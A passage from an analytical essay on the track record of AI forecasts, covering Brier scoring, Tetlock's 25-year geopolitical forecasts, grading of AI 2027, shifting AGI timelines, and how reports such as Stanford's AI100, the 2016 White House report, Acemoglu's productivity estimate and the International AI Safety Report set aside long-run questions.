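- if the event happens: (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01
- if it doesn't: (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81

A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. Someone who always answers 50% always scores 0.25. Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes 70% but announces 90% to sound decisive, their expected score is 0.25, compared with 0.21 if they had announced 70%.

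The score on a single forecast means little, but the average over hundreds of forecasts reflects two separate skills. One is calibration, which means that events given a 10% chance happen about a tenth of the time. The other is telling the events that will happen from those that won't. If a tenth of the events on a list happen, a person who answers 10% to every question is perfectly calibrated but gives no indication of which events are more likely.

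Forecasts for 2050 can't be scored yet. The expert panel's answers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by that year, which will score 0.36 if AGI arrives by then and 0.16 if it doesn't. It could take up to 24 years to find out which, and the score will still be based on a single event.

Some parts of a long-range forecast can be checked sooner. The researchers surveyed in 2023 gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027, and we will know at the end of next year whether it did. But forecasters with medians of 2050 and 2100 both think HLMI by 2027 is very unlikely, so the result will tell us little about whose forecast is better.

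### Nuclear weapons and borders, 25 years on

Forecasts on other subjects have had more time to be tested. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts that the psychologist Philip Tetlock had collected in 1988 and 1997. Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or groups would openly declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group did the same for 40 possible secessions and border changes.

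The team compared them with two simple rules. One always predicts no change. The other gives every country the true average rate of change, which nobody could have known in advance, so it is harder to beat than it sounds. These are the average Brier scores:

| | No change | True average rate | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
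| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Specialists in nuclear proliferation beat both rules over 10 and 25 years, but not over five, when almost nothing had happened. On average, they gave the countries that went nuclear a 72% chance of doing so within 25 years, and the others 9%. Non-specialists gave 52% and 13%. On borders, everyone beat the simple rules, but people who had written about secession and border disputes did no better than those who hadn't.

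Some people can forecast some things 25 years ahead, which sceptics had called impossible, but the evidence is limited. All the successes on nuclear weapons concern India, Pakistan and North Korea, so a specialist who was right to worry about those three countries would appear very accurate. Tetlock and colleagues also deliberately chose slow-moving subjects that forecasters had a chance of predicting, which they describe as "posing easy questions in a placid period of history".

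In 1997 the proliferation specialists put the chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat within ten years at 5%, and the others put it at 13%. No such war occurred, so the specialists scored better. The team calculated that if one had, the specialists' average score on nuclear war would have been 0.85 and the others' 0.73, where higher is worse. Forecasters who dismiss sudden events therefore look more accurate in periods when none happen. The arrival of AGI would have no precedent and no list of twenty comparable countries, which makes it much more like the nuclear war question than the questions about individual countries that the specialists did well on.

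### Technology forecasts for 2000 and 2020

Studies of technology forecasts seem more relevant, but their results differ widely. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) assessed 81 predictions about land warfare in 2020 from five works written between 1991 and 2000, including a thriller by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists judged whether each prediction had come true, giving partial credit for partial success. The average score was 0.76 out of 1, with 0.87 for predictions about sensors, communications and other information technology, and 0.65 for those about weapons, armour and vehicles.

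Another study, by Fye and colleagues in 2013, found that only 14% of technology forecasts made 11 or more years ahead were successful.

Much of the gap comes from how the studies define success. Fye and colleagues required the technology to arrive within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date. A forecast made in 2000 for 2020 would succeed only if the technology appeared between 2014 and 2026. Kott and Perconti required only that the technology exist by 2020, anywhere in the world, as a tested system, a product on sale or an experimental deployment. A technology that arrived in 2005 would pass their test but fail the stricter one. People who argue about AGI mostly accept that it will come some day but disagree about when, so the stricter test is more relevant to their disagreement.

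Kott and Perconti's figure also depends on how they chose and scored the predictions. They left out those too vague to judge, such as a "growing role of information". They turned hedged statements into flat ones, so that "X may be possible if research goes well" became "X will be available". As a result, they didn't test how well forecasters judged uncertainty. They didn't count technologies that nobody had predicted, an omission they call profound. They also didn't compare the forecasts with a simple baseline. A well-informed officer who only listed the weapons already under development in 1995 might have done equally well.

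*The Year 2000*, published by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener in 1967, was also more accurate about information technology than about other fields. Richard Albright later judged about 80% of its predictions about computers and communications correct, and fewer than half of those in every other field. He suggested that this was because computing was already getting steadily cheaper in 1967, which gave forecasters a trend to follow. AI forecasters have similar trends to follow in chips and software efficiency, but they can't tell from a cost trend alone how cheap computing must become before a machine can do a lawyer's job.

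A smaller study shows how little some of these percentages mean. In 1981, researchers made 18 yes-or-no predictions about mental health care, and 13 (72%) had proved right by 2011. Someone tossing a coin would get at least 13 right about one time in twenty.

Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* reviews this literature and finds it hard to learn from. Old forecasts are often too vague to judge, or nobody kept the records needed to check them. Open Philanthropy also commissioned a new study of long-range forecasts and had trouble drawing lessons from it. A better study would have to start with precise probabilities and then wait at least ten years.

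### Sixty years of predicting AI

People have been giving dates for human-level AI since the 1950s. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed a collection of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date. The commonest answer was that it would arrive in 15 to 25 years. The predictions contradicted one another, and the newer ones looked much like older ones that had already failed. (The pair also tested the joke that everyone predicts AI for just before their own death, and found no evidence for it.)

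Armstrong and Sotala also mistakenly concluded that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from everyone else's. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their spreadsheet had no column for expertise. They had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction *relied* on expert authority, so Ray Kurzweil and I. J. Good each appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala agreed, and when Armstrong sorted the predictions again, the groups differed. People working specifically on AGI put it 10 to 25 years away in 54% of cases, compared with 27% for other AI researchers. The data were very sparse, and a difference between groups doesn't show which group was right.

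This history is a good reason to distrust a round number like "twenty years" when it comes without an argument, but it is weak evidence that AGI is far away. Until a one-time event happens, every forecast whose date has passed will have been wrong, whether the event is one year away or a hundred.

### Forecasts that have come due

Since 2022, forecasters have given probabilities for precise questions about AI, and many of the answers are now in. The largest collection comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 domain experts and superforecasters answered questions about threats to humanity. According to Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, four months of discussion hardly moved either side. By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters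 get right and wrong* reports how people had done. These are the average chances they gave to what AI actually achieved:

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

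On the Olympiad question, the experts' forecast of 8.6% has a Brier score of 0.84 and the superforecasters' forecast of 2.3% has a score of 0.95. Both are far worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would have scored.

Domain experts' more accurate forecasts about AI may not mean that they understand it better than superforecasters do. The experts also expected more progress on two climate technologies, and there their forecasts were less accurate. They had expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters had expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the experts had forecast 0.60 million and the superforecasters 0.32 million. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

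Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a rule that extended the current trend, or even one that predicted no change. The median of everyone's answers was much more accurate, but still didn't beat extending the trend. Many of the questions were about rare events or slow changes, where such rules work well.

A group that expected fast progress did better on benchmarks. In the survey of 421 people that Epoch AI analysed, half expected HLMI by 2030. Most had heard of the survey through a newsletter or posts about AI. Early in 2025 they forecast where things would stand at the end of the year:

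| | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
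| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

OpenAI soon announced a new model that raised the starting figures for three of the benchmarks, so some respondents had better figures to work from than others. Even so, two of the five median forecasts were almost exact. The same respondents underestimated revenue by about half and expected the public to be three times as worried as it was.

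Progress then exceeded even the forecasts of people who had expected a lot. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares several groups' forecasts with what happened over the previous 18 months. Benjamin Todd had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and critics accused him of believing the companies' hype. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI had reached 94% by September 2026.

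By Todd's account, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Hardly anyone foresaw AI's progress in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd had given it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. OpenAI published its computer-checked Navier–Stokes solution in September 2026.

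Todd says he made two mistakes. He expected the faster trend that began in 2024 to slow partway back to the old one, and it didn't. He also read benchmark scores too literally. A rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a later rise from 10% to 20%, so a low score is a bad guide to how long the remaining progress will take.

His comparison is biased towards finding forecasts too low, because many of them were for the end of 2026 and he published in October. By then, only a forecast that was too low could already have been proved wrong. The spring panel's forecast of time horizons has the same problem. By May a model had almost reached the 3.4 hours that the panel's experts expected for the end of the year. Their forecast implied a doubling about every seven months. Kokotajlo was assuming four months at the time, which would give more than six hours by the end of the year. The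 early result favours the faster rate, but the comparison won't be complete until 31 December.

Still, forecasts whose deadlines have passed show a similar pattern, and the pattern isn't new. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* describes an earlier contest, with prize money, in which people also underestimated benchmark scores. They overestimated the growth of computing power and, to a lesser extent, AI's economic indicators. But Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looked back at an older survey, from 2016, that had asked 352 AI researchers about 32 milestones, and judged their expectations about right overall.

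### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, made detailed month-by-month predictions that can be checked against events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, estimated in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July they added that newer data pointed to about 75%. A change that the scenario puts a year away would take about 18 months at 65% of the predicted pace and 16 months at 75%.

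Individual results varied widely around the average. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than predicted, but the company's valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose only to 74.5% by mid-2025, below the 85% predicted in the scenario. Time horizons were either slightly ahead of schedule or a third behind it, depending on whether one uses the intended trajectory or the one published by mistake.

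How to average the predictions is also a judgement. Lifland and Kokotajlo got 58% to 66% when they averaged by category, but a mean of 75% and a median of 84% when they averaged over individual predictions. By August, with a different set of predictions, Lifland and colleagues put the figure at 70% to 90%. Their least accurate prediction was about how prominent AI would be in the public mind. One reader objected that this has no bearing on how fast the technology improves, and Kokotajlo's team partly agreed. Another prediction for mid-2026, that the Chinese state would merge the country's AI projects, hadn't come true either.

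The *AI 2027* team should have expected progress to run somewhat behind their scenario, so a result of 75% is not a poor one. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggested reading it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", one that the team thought reality had perhaps a one in five chance of matching or outpacing. Progress was also much faster than most other forecasters had predicted, which makes *AI 2027* one of the more accurate forecasts of the period.

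The forecasters behind AI 2027 graded their own work, though they published the data. More importantly, the events that made the scenario famous come after the period they graded. In the scenario, AI takes over AI research during 2027 and then improves very quickly. The scenario's record on revenue and benchmarks in 2025 and 2026 is evidence about the lead-up to that point, but provides very little evidence about what happens afterwards.

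### Later, then earlier

The same forecasters have changed their dates several times. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists their median dates for AGI, by which they mean top-expert-dominating AI. The figures for April 2026 come from the project's statement that both medians had moved earlier by about a year and a half.

| | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
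|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July or August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The forecasters moved their dates slightly earlier again in August 2026, and earlier still in November 2026, after METR's assessment of Anthropic. Some newspapers had exaggerated the delay by comparing the old *most likely* year, 2027, with a new median of around 2030, although Kokotajlo's old median was 2028.

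One reading is that these people respond to evidence. They explain each change in public, often by pointing to facts about the world. In April 2026, for instance, new models had kept up the fast growth in time horizons, and coding agents had become far more useful. Ignoring such evidence would make their forecasts worse. Some movement towards later dates is also unavoidable. If someone gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in each year that it hasn't yet arrived, their median is always about six and a half years away. Each year without AGI then moves the median date back by a year, even though they haven't changed their mind.

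The record also supports the other reading, that the forecasts are unstable. Some changes came from the forecasters' tools. Lifland's median moved two years later in July 2025, partly because he had corrected errors in his model, and another two years in November because of early results from the model's replacement. Kokotajlo cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. In August the team also specified that its dates assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, which it had previously left unclear, so the older and newer dates may not be forecasts of quite the same thing.

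A two-year swing looks less dramatic given how uncertain the forecasters themselves were. In August, Brendan Halstead, the third author, put the chance of an automated coder at 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. When probabilities are spread this widely, modest evidence can move the median by two years. Treating the median as precise, and rewriting a plan every quarter because of it, would be a mistake.

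More troubling, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts remained about four years apart after the two had shared evidence and a model for years. When a reader asked in August what might bring their forecasts closer, Lifland conceded that the gap was "somewhat concerning". If two close colleagues can look at every new result and still disagree by that much, their disagreement must come from something other than the results.

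### From two years to twenty

People who were right about 2025 and 2026 now get more attention when they talk about 2045, but forecasters can agree about the next few years and disagree about the decades after. Suppose Ana expects fast progress to continue indefinitely, Ben expects it to continue until 2028 and then stop for decades, and Carl thought it would stop in 2025. Each forecasts whether AI will have ten particular capabilities by the end of 2026. Ana and Ben give each capability a 90% chance, and Carl gives each 20%. If AI has nine of the ten by then, Ana and Ben both have an average Brier score of 0.09, and Carl has 0.58 (lower is better), so the scores count against Carl's view but give no reason to prefer Ana's forecast for 2045 to Ben's.

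The record on questions about 2026 is a good reason to stop listening to Carl, but it gives no reason to prefer Ana's view of 2045 to Ben's, though the two views have nothing in common. Adding another hundred questions about 2026 wouldn't help to choose between them.

In Epoch AI's survey, when people expected high-level machine intelligence made little difference to how accurately they forecast 2025. Lifland and Ege Erdil, who expects AGI to take several decades, disagree less about what scores AI will get than about what those scores imply about AI's ability to replace workers. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between people's accuracy on the first 38 questions and their views of the risks by 2100. The participants were similar in accuracy and most of the questions weren't about AI, so a link could still exist, but these data don't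 show that better forecasters take one side on long-run risk.

Tetlock's nuclear specialists are the best counterexample. Their forecasts were more accurate than those of non-specialists over ten years and still more accurate over 25, and the team suspects that people with an early advantage lose accuracy more slowly. The specialists had lasting knowledge of which governments wanted the bomb and what stood in their way. Experts disagree about whether anyone has comparable knowledge of AI. Even in the nuclear case, knowing who had the better record didn't help with a 100-year forecast, because the specialists put the chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat within that time at 40% and the non-specialists put it at 42%.

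Short-run accuracy is particularly weak evidence about ceilings. Suppose an ability measures 1 today and roughly doubles each year at first, then slows as it nears a limit, following the S-shaped curve that statisticians call logistic:

| | Limit of 100 | Limit of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| After 3 years | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| After 5 years | 24 | 31 |
| After 10 years | 91 | 506 |

After three years, ordinary measurement error would hide the difference between the two curves. A forecaster could have correctly predicted 7.7 without knowing anything about the limit. The record does rule out the lowest ceilings, so anyone who thought in 2024 that language models were about to level off was wrong. But a ceiling somewhat above the present level would have produced the same record as no ceiling at all.

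Short-run forecasts of AI's social effects were too low on revenue and too high on public concern. Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd notes that they were right. But the lack of a large effect so far, like flat productivity statistics, is consistent with both a transformation that starts slowly and no transformation at all.

More informative results are due in 2030, when the next group of tournament questions closes. They will show whether the people who were most accurate over three years were also the most accurate over eight. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. Both groups will score almost perfectly if he hasn't, but if he has, superforecasters will score 0.98 and domain experts 0.83, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1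 is the worst possible score.

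## How published assessments leave out the long run

Accurate forecasts about 2026 can't show which analysts are right about 2045, so many don't try to forecast that far ahead. Deferral is the decision to leave long-run questions out of an assessment or postpone them.

Someone assessing AI in schools, for example, could draw the boundary in four ways:

- **By date.** She could stop at 2035.
- **By capability.** She could set aside any AI able to replace a teacher altogether.
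- **By standard of evidence.** She could count only effects that researchers have measured in trials.
- **By scenario.** She could work out what follows if progress stays steady, and promise nothing if it doesn't.

These boundaries exclude different things, since an assessment limited to the near future can still cover very capable AI. Many assessments combine several boundaries without always listing all of them.

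### Stanford's report on city life in 2030

In September 2016 a panel of 17 experts published *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* for the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence. It was the first report in a series that Stanford University intends to continue for at least a century. The panel looked 15 years back and 15 years ahead at eight areas of life in a typical North American city, including transport, health care, education and work.

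The organisers left out cities elsewhere because they vary too much for one panel to cover in the time. Military uses fell outside a study of city life. The panel also set aside general intelligence because, as Grosz and Stone (2018) write in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact*, specialised AI was already spreading through daily life, whereas general intelligence was "much further from realization". (Barbara Grosz chaired the committee that set the panel's task, and Peter Stone chaired the panel.) The panel also gave little weight to views it found excessively optimistic or pessimistic.

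As well as setting a date, the panel limited the capabilities it considered by assuming that each application would need "years of focused research and a careful, unique construction". Grosz and Stone gave the example of a system that can drive a car but can't fold laundry, because the two jobs need very different algorithms. In 2018 they wrote that an AI that could do both was still "science fiction".

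That assumption proved wrong long before 2030. A single language model can now write software, draft a tax return and solve research problems in mathematics, and nobody had to build a separate system for each. Some of the panel's findings don't depend on the assumption, including its finding that medical AI will help patients only if doctors trust it. But the panel also expected AI to replace tasks rather than whole jobs, which is harder to rely on if one system can do many of the tasks in a job.

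In one place the panel went well beyond the scope of its study, writing that a race of superhuman robots was not "on the horizon or probably even possible". A study of eight areas of city life over 15 years might support a claim about what is on the horizon, but it provides no evidence about what is possible.

Stanford plans a new panel about every five years, which gives later experts a chance to correct such mistakes. The organisers had expected to spend several years preparing for the first panel, but within months they saw that AI was entering daily life too quickly to wait that long.

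### The White House on "General AI"

A month later the White House released *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a report by the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the US government. The report drew its main boundary at a level of capability, using "General AI" for a system that behaves at least as intelligently as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. The council's technology committee concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent General AI "should have little impact on current policy".

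The committee left out the long run partly because it agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts, that General AI was at least decades away. The covering letter called it "very unlikely" within 20 years, or by 2036. The committee acknowledged that expert estimates ran from 2030 to centuries away, but it also recalled how often people had been too optimistic about AI. Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that computers would beat people at chess within ten years, but it took forty years.

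The consensus that human-level AI was very unlikely within 20 years was weaker than it sounded. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) reproduces a passage in which the council cited a survey where half of the AI researchers gave human-level AI at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2040. Researchers who gave it even odds or better within 24 years could hardly have thought it very unlikely within 20. The council described the survey's predictions as highly uncertain.

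The committee's other reason, which didn't depend on a date, was that the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. It should deal with existing problems of security, privacy and safety, and pay for research on longer-term capabilities. The White House therefore left the long run out of most policy but kept it in science funding. MIRI, a research institute that worries about superhuman AI, called the result "very promising" because of that support for research.

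This argument works only for some policies. Hiring technical experts into government makes sense whether superintelligence is five years away or impossible. A pause in advanced AI development, which Sanders and Casar now propose, makes much less sense if superintelligence is impossible. So the 2016 conclusion supports the measures the committee had in mind, such as rules for self-driving cars and drones, but not necessarily every measure under discussion today.

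The council also asked researchers how the government might notice that General AI was approaching. Some suggested watching for success at broad, loosely defined tasks, such as a robot that could clean a house as well as a person. Others would look for a single method that could solve problems that had each needed a separate one. A third group named specific technical problems, above all "transfer learning", in which a system applies what it has learned to new kinds of task. Large language models have since made much progress towards a single method and transfer learning. Household robots have lagged far behind, so an official who was waiting for the cleaning robot would have missed this progress.

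### Acemoglu's ten-year estimate

The economist Daron Acemoglu drew his boundary mainly by a standard of evidence. Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, estimates how much AI will raise US productivity in ten years, using effects that other researchers had already measured or estimated. He treats the economy as a large collection of tasks. If AI makes some of them cheaper, then

productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

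This is a version of Hulten's theorem. "Productivity" here means total factor productivity (TFP), the amount an economy produces from a given quantity of labour and capital.

Acemoglu took the share of tasks from two studies. The first implies that about 20% of US work, weighted by wages, consists of tasks exposed to AI, meaning that AI could do them or help with them. The second looked at computer vision and found that companies could profitably use AI for only 23% of the exposed tasks. He applied that percentage to AI in general:

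0.20 × 0.23 = 0.046

For the cost saving, he averaged the results of two experiments, one on professional writing and one on customer support, to get a 27% saving in labour costs. Labour makes up a little over half of the cost of the tasks concerned, so the overall saving is 14.4%. The estimate is then

0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

or 0.66% over the whole decade. Acemoglu presents this as an upper limit, because both experiments used tasks that are easy to learn and have a clear measure of success. In many other tasks the right decision depends on context and nobody can easily tell whether it was right. He guesses that at most 73% of the exposed tasks are easy, and that AI will save about a quarter as much on the hard ones:

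0.66% × (0.73 + 0.27 × 0.25) ≈ 0.53%

GDP could rise by more than productivity, because firms would also invest more. In his main estimates, GDP rises by 0.93% to 1.16% over ten years, or by up to 1.56% if firms invest as heavily as they did in earlier kinds of automation. He warns that higher GDP doesn't always mean people are better off. In a speculative example, AI increases spending on addictive social media and on defence against cyberattacks, which raises GDP by 2% but lowers welfare by 0.72%.

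### What the estimate assumes about capability

Acemoglu's equation doesn't make the answer small by itself. These are the results if the cost saving stays at 14.4% and only the share of tasks changes:

| Share of tasks affected | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| 4.6% (Acemoglu's estimate) | 0.66% |
| 20% (every exposed task) | 2.9% |
| 50% | 7.2% |
| 100% | 14.4% |

If AI affected half of all tasks, the gain would be about 7%, eleven times Acemoglu's figure. Goldman Sachs predicted a similar gain in 2023, a 7% rise in global GDP, and Acemoglu set out to question that forecast. Two economists who accept the same theory could therefore reach estimates that differ by a factor of eleven because they disagree about how much work AI will be useful for.

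The cost saving matters as much as the share of tasks. Acemoglu mentions a forecast by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which GDP doubles in ten years. No share of tasks could produce that growth with a saving of 14.4%, so anyone who expects it must think that AI will do a lot of work for a small fraction of today's cost, or that it will do something the equation leaves out.

The equation is also only an approximation for small changes. If AI did half of all tasks at no cost, the equation would give a gain of 50%. But even an economy that needed every task in fixed proportions could double its output by moving all its workers and machines to the other half. The approximation gets worse as AI gets more capable.

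Acemoglu's estimate leaves out gains from improving tasks that machines already do. It also leaves out AI's effects on science, because large advances of that kind "do not seem likely within the 10-year time frame". Forecasts with short timelines rely mainly on AI speeding up research, so an estimate that excludes this effect can't count as evidence against them.

The estimate shows only that if AI affects about as many tasks as those early studies implied, and saves about as much on each, its effect on productivity over ten years will be hard to notice. Analysts can replace the inputs as better ones appear, and the newer ones won't all be higher. The agents of 2026 can do far more than the models tested in the two 2023 experiments, but including METR's 2025 trial, in which AI slowed experienced programmers down, would have lowered the average saving.

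### Two higher estimates

Other economists have combined the same kinds of evidence and estimated larger effects. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, projected in 2025 that AI would make US productivity and GDP 1.5% higher by 2035. A 2024 OECD paper put AI's contribution to annual TFP growth at 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points over ten years, which compounds to a total of 2.5% to 6.2%.

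| | AI's effect after about ten years |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu | TFP up to 0.66% higher; GDP about 1% higher |
| Penn Wharton | Productivity and GDP 1.5% higher |
| OECD | TFP 2.5% to 6.2% higher |

Acemoglu's and Penn Wharton's GDP figures differ modestly, but the OECD's are much higher. With Acemoglu's cost saving of 14.4%, AI would have to affect between 17% and 43% of all tasks to produce the OECD's figures, compared with his 4.6%. The OECD's economists allowed for faster adoption and, at the top of their range, for AI that can do more.

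The Penn Wharton group also looked much further ahead. It expects AI to have raised GDP by nearly 3% by 2055 and by 3.7% by 2075. It estimates that AI's boost to annual growth will peak at about 0.2 percentage points in the early 2030s, then fade as firms finish adopting the technology. The group allows savings on labour costs to rise from about 25% to 40%, but it doesn't model machines that do whole jobs better than people, so its projection doesn't show what superhuman AI would do to the economy by 2075.

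### The scope of *AI as Normal Technology*

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades. Their thesis is that a new technology has to pass through four stages, each with its own speed limits, and that faster progress in the first stage doesn't remove the limits in the others. In Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, the stages look roughly like this:

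| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention of methods and capabilities | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
| Innovation in products | An AI code editor | Trials of whether users do better | A capable model may still be unreliable |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Users need time to learn, and safety matters |
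| Adaptation by society | Software tailored to each person | Economic indicators | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

In law, for example, a model might pass the bar exam, which is a measure of capability. But lawyers' daily work isn't answering exam questions, so a company still has to build a product that doesn't invent cases. Law firms then have to learn where it helps, and courts may have to change their rules. If both sides in a lawsuit get the same tool, they might produce more documents, and society would never benefit from the productivity gain.

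Slow adoption can also slow invention. Narayanan argues that developers have used up most of what models can learn from the internet, so AI now has to learn by doing. Self-driving cars took decades partly because they needed experience on real roads, which companies could collect only as fast as they could safely put cars there.

Evidence on the speed of adoption depends heavily on what people count. Narayanan cites a finding that about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. In a September 2025 guide to their thesis in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, he and Kapoor dispute the significance of ChatGPT's rapid early growth. They think its first 100 million users were mostly trying it out of curiosity, and that the next 100 million took about a year. Growth since then has been fast, and OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September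 2026. But their point about how deeply people use AI doesn't depend on the number of users. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of users chose one on a given day.

Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis covers a limited period. They describe a future in which AI is far more advanced than today and much human work consists of controlling it, but they don't claim that progress will stop there. "What comes after it? We do not know", they write. They compare themselves with someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have thought about an industrial world but had no hope of predicting electricity or computers.

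They stop there partly because they don't know what comes later, and partly because they reject "fast takeoff" and so expect to see the next stage coming in time to prepare for it. If AI could go from its present level to superintelligence within a year or two, there might be no time to reassess. Their boundary therefore depends on there being no fast takeoff, as well as on a level of capability. They describe what they consider the median outcome and give no probabilities, so readers have to judge for themselves how likely the exceptions are.

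In their 2025 guide, they clarify that they expect slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough is a reason to accept or reject their view. When the *AI 2027* forecasters asked them what the world would look like in 2027, they answered that it would be much like 2025. They declined to give scenarios for 2035 or 2045, which they think make sense only to people who already expect superintelligence. They also warned that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong.

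In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan replied in *AI as Normal Technology* to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their view of jobs but not of safety. They explained that slow diffusion supports only their conclusions about the labour market, not about AI-assisted attacks, because attackers don't have to wait for organisations to reorganise. Their argument about misuse depends on whether defenders can gain as much from AI as attackers do and whether governments invest in resilience.

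Two months later, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, the outline of a conference talk, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity". The framework can inform decisions about training, regulation and adoption as long as change stays gradual, but it can't show that change will stay gradual. For that, the pair rely on a separate argument that better AI can't remove bottlenecks outside the technology.

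### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* could not easily be built around a single scenario, because its contributors disagree with one another, as do the governments they write for. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the project. The first full edition, published in January 2025, covered only general-purpose AI, which can perform many kinds of task, and made no policy recommendations. It concluded that progress in capabilities over the coming months and years might be slow, rapid or extremely rapid, and that there was evidence for each possibility.

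They treated the most extreme risk, that people could lose control of AI, in a similar way. They recorded that some experts found it implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. A minister reading this gets a fair account of the dispute, but can't learn from it which side has the better case or what probability to use.

The second edition, in February 2026, narrowed its focus to "emerging risks", those that arise from the most capable AI systems. In the fastest of the OECD's four scenarios for 2030, AI might match or surpass people in most or all cognitive abilities.

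The Stanford panel also stopped at 2030, but it treated general-purpose AI as too remote to discuss. Ten years later, experts using the same end date counted human-level AI among the plausible outcomes.

A government can use a set of four scenarios without probabilities to look for policies that would help in all of them, or to find out which of its plans would fail if progress accelerated. It can't use them to decide how much to spend on preparing for acceleration rather than for a plateau, because that depends partly on how likely each is.

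The project's cutoff date for evidence also caused problems. The team finished writing the first edition on 5 December 2024. Before it appeared the following month, OpenAI announced results for its o3 model that were far better than earlier ones on several difficult benchmarks, and Bengio had to add a note about them. By autumn 2025 the team had decided that AI was changing too quickly for one report a year, so it published a short update on capabilities in October and another on safeguards in November, before the second edition.

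The February 2026 edition is now out of date in important respects because it appeared before the Navier–Stokes proof and METR's assessment of Anthropic, both of which are relevant to judging which of the four scenarios the world is in.

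## Whether leaving out the long run can be defended

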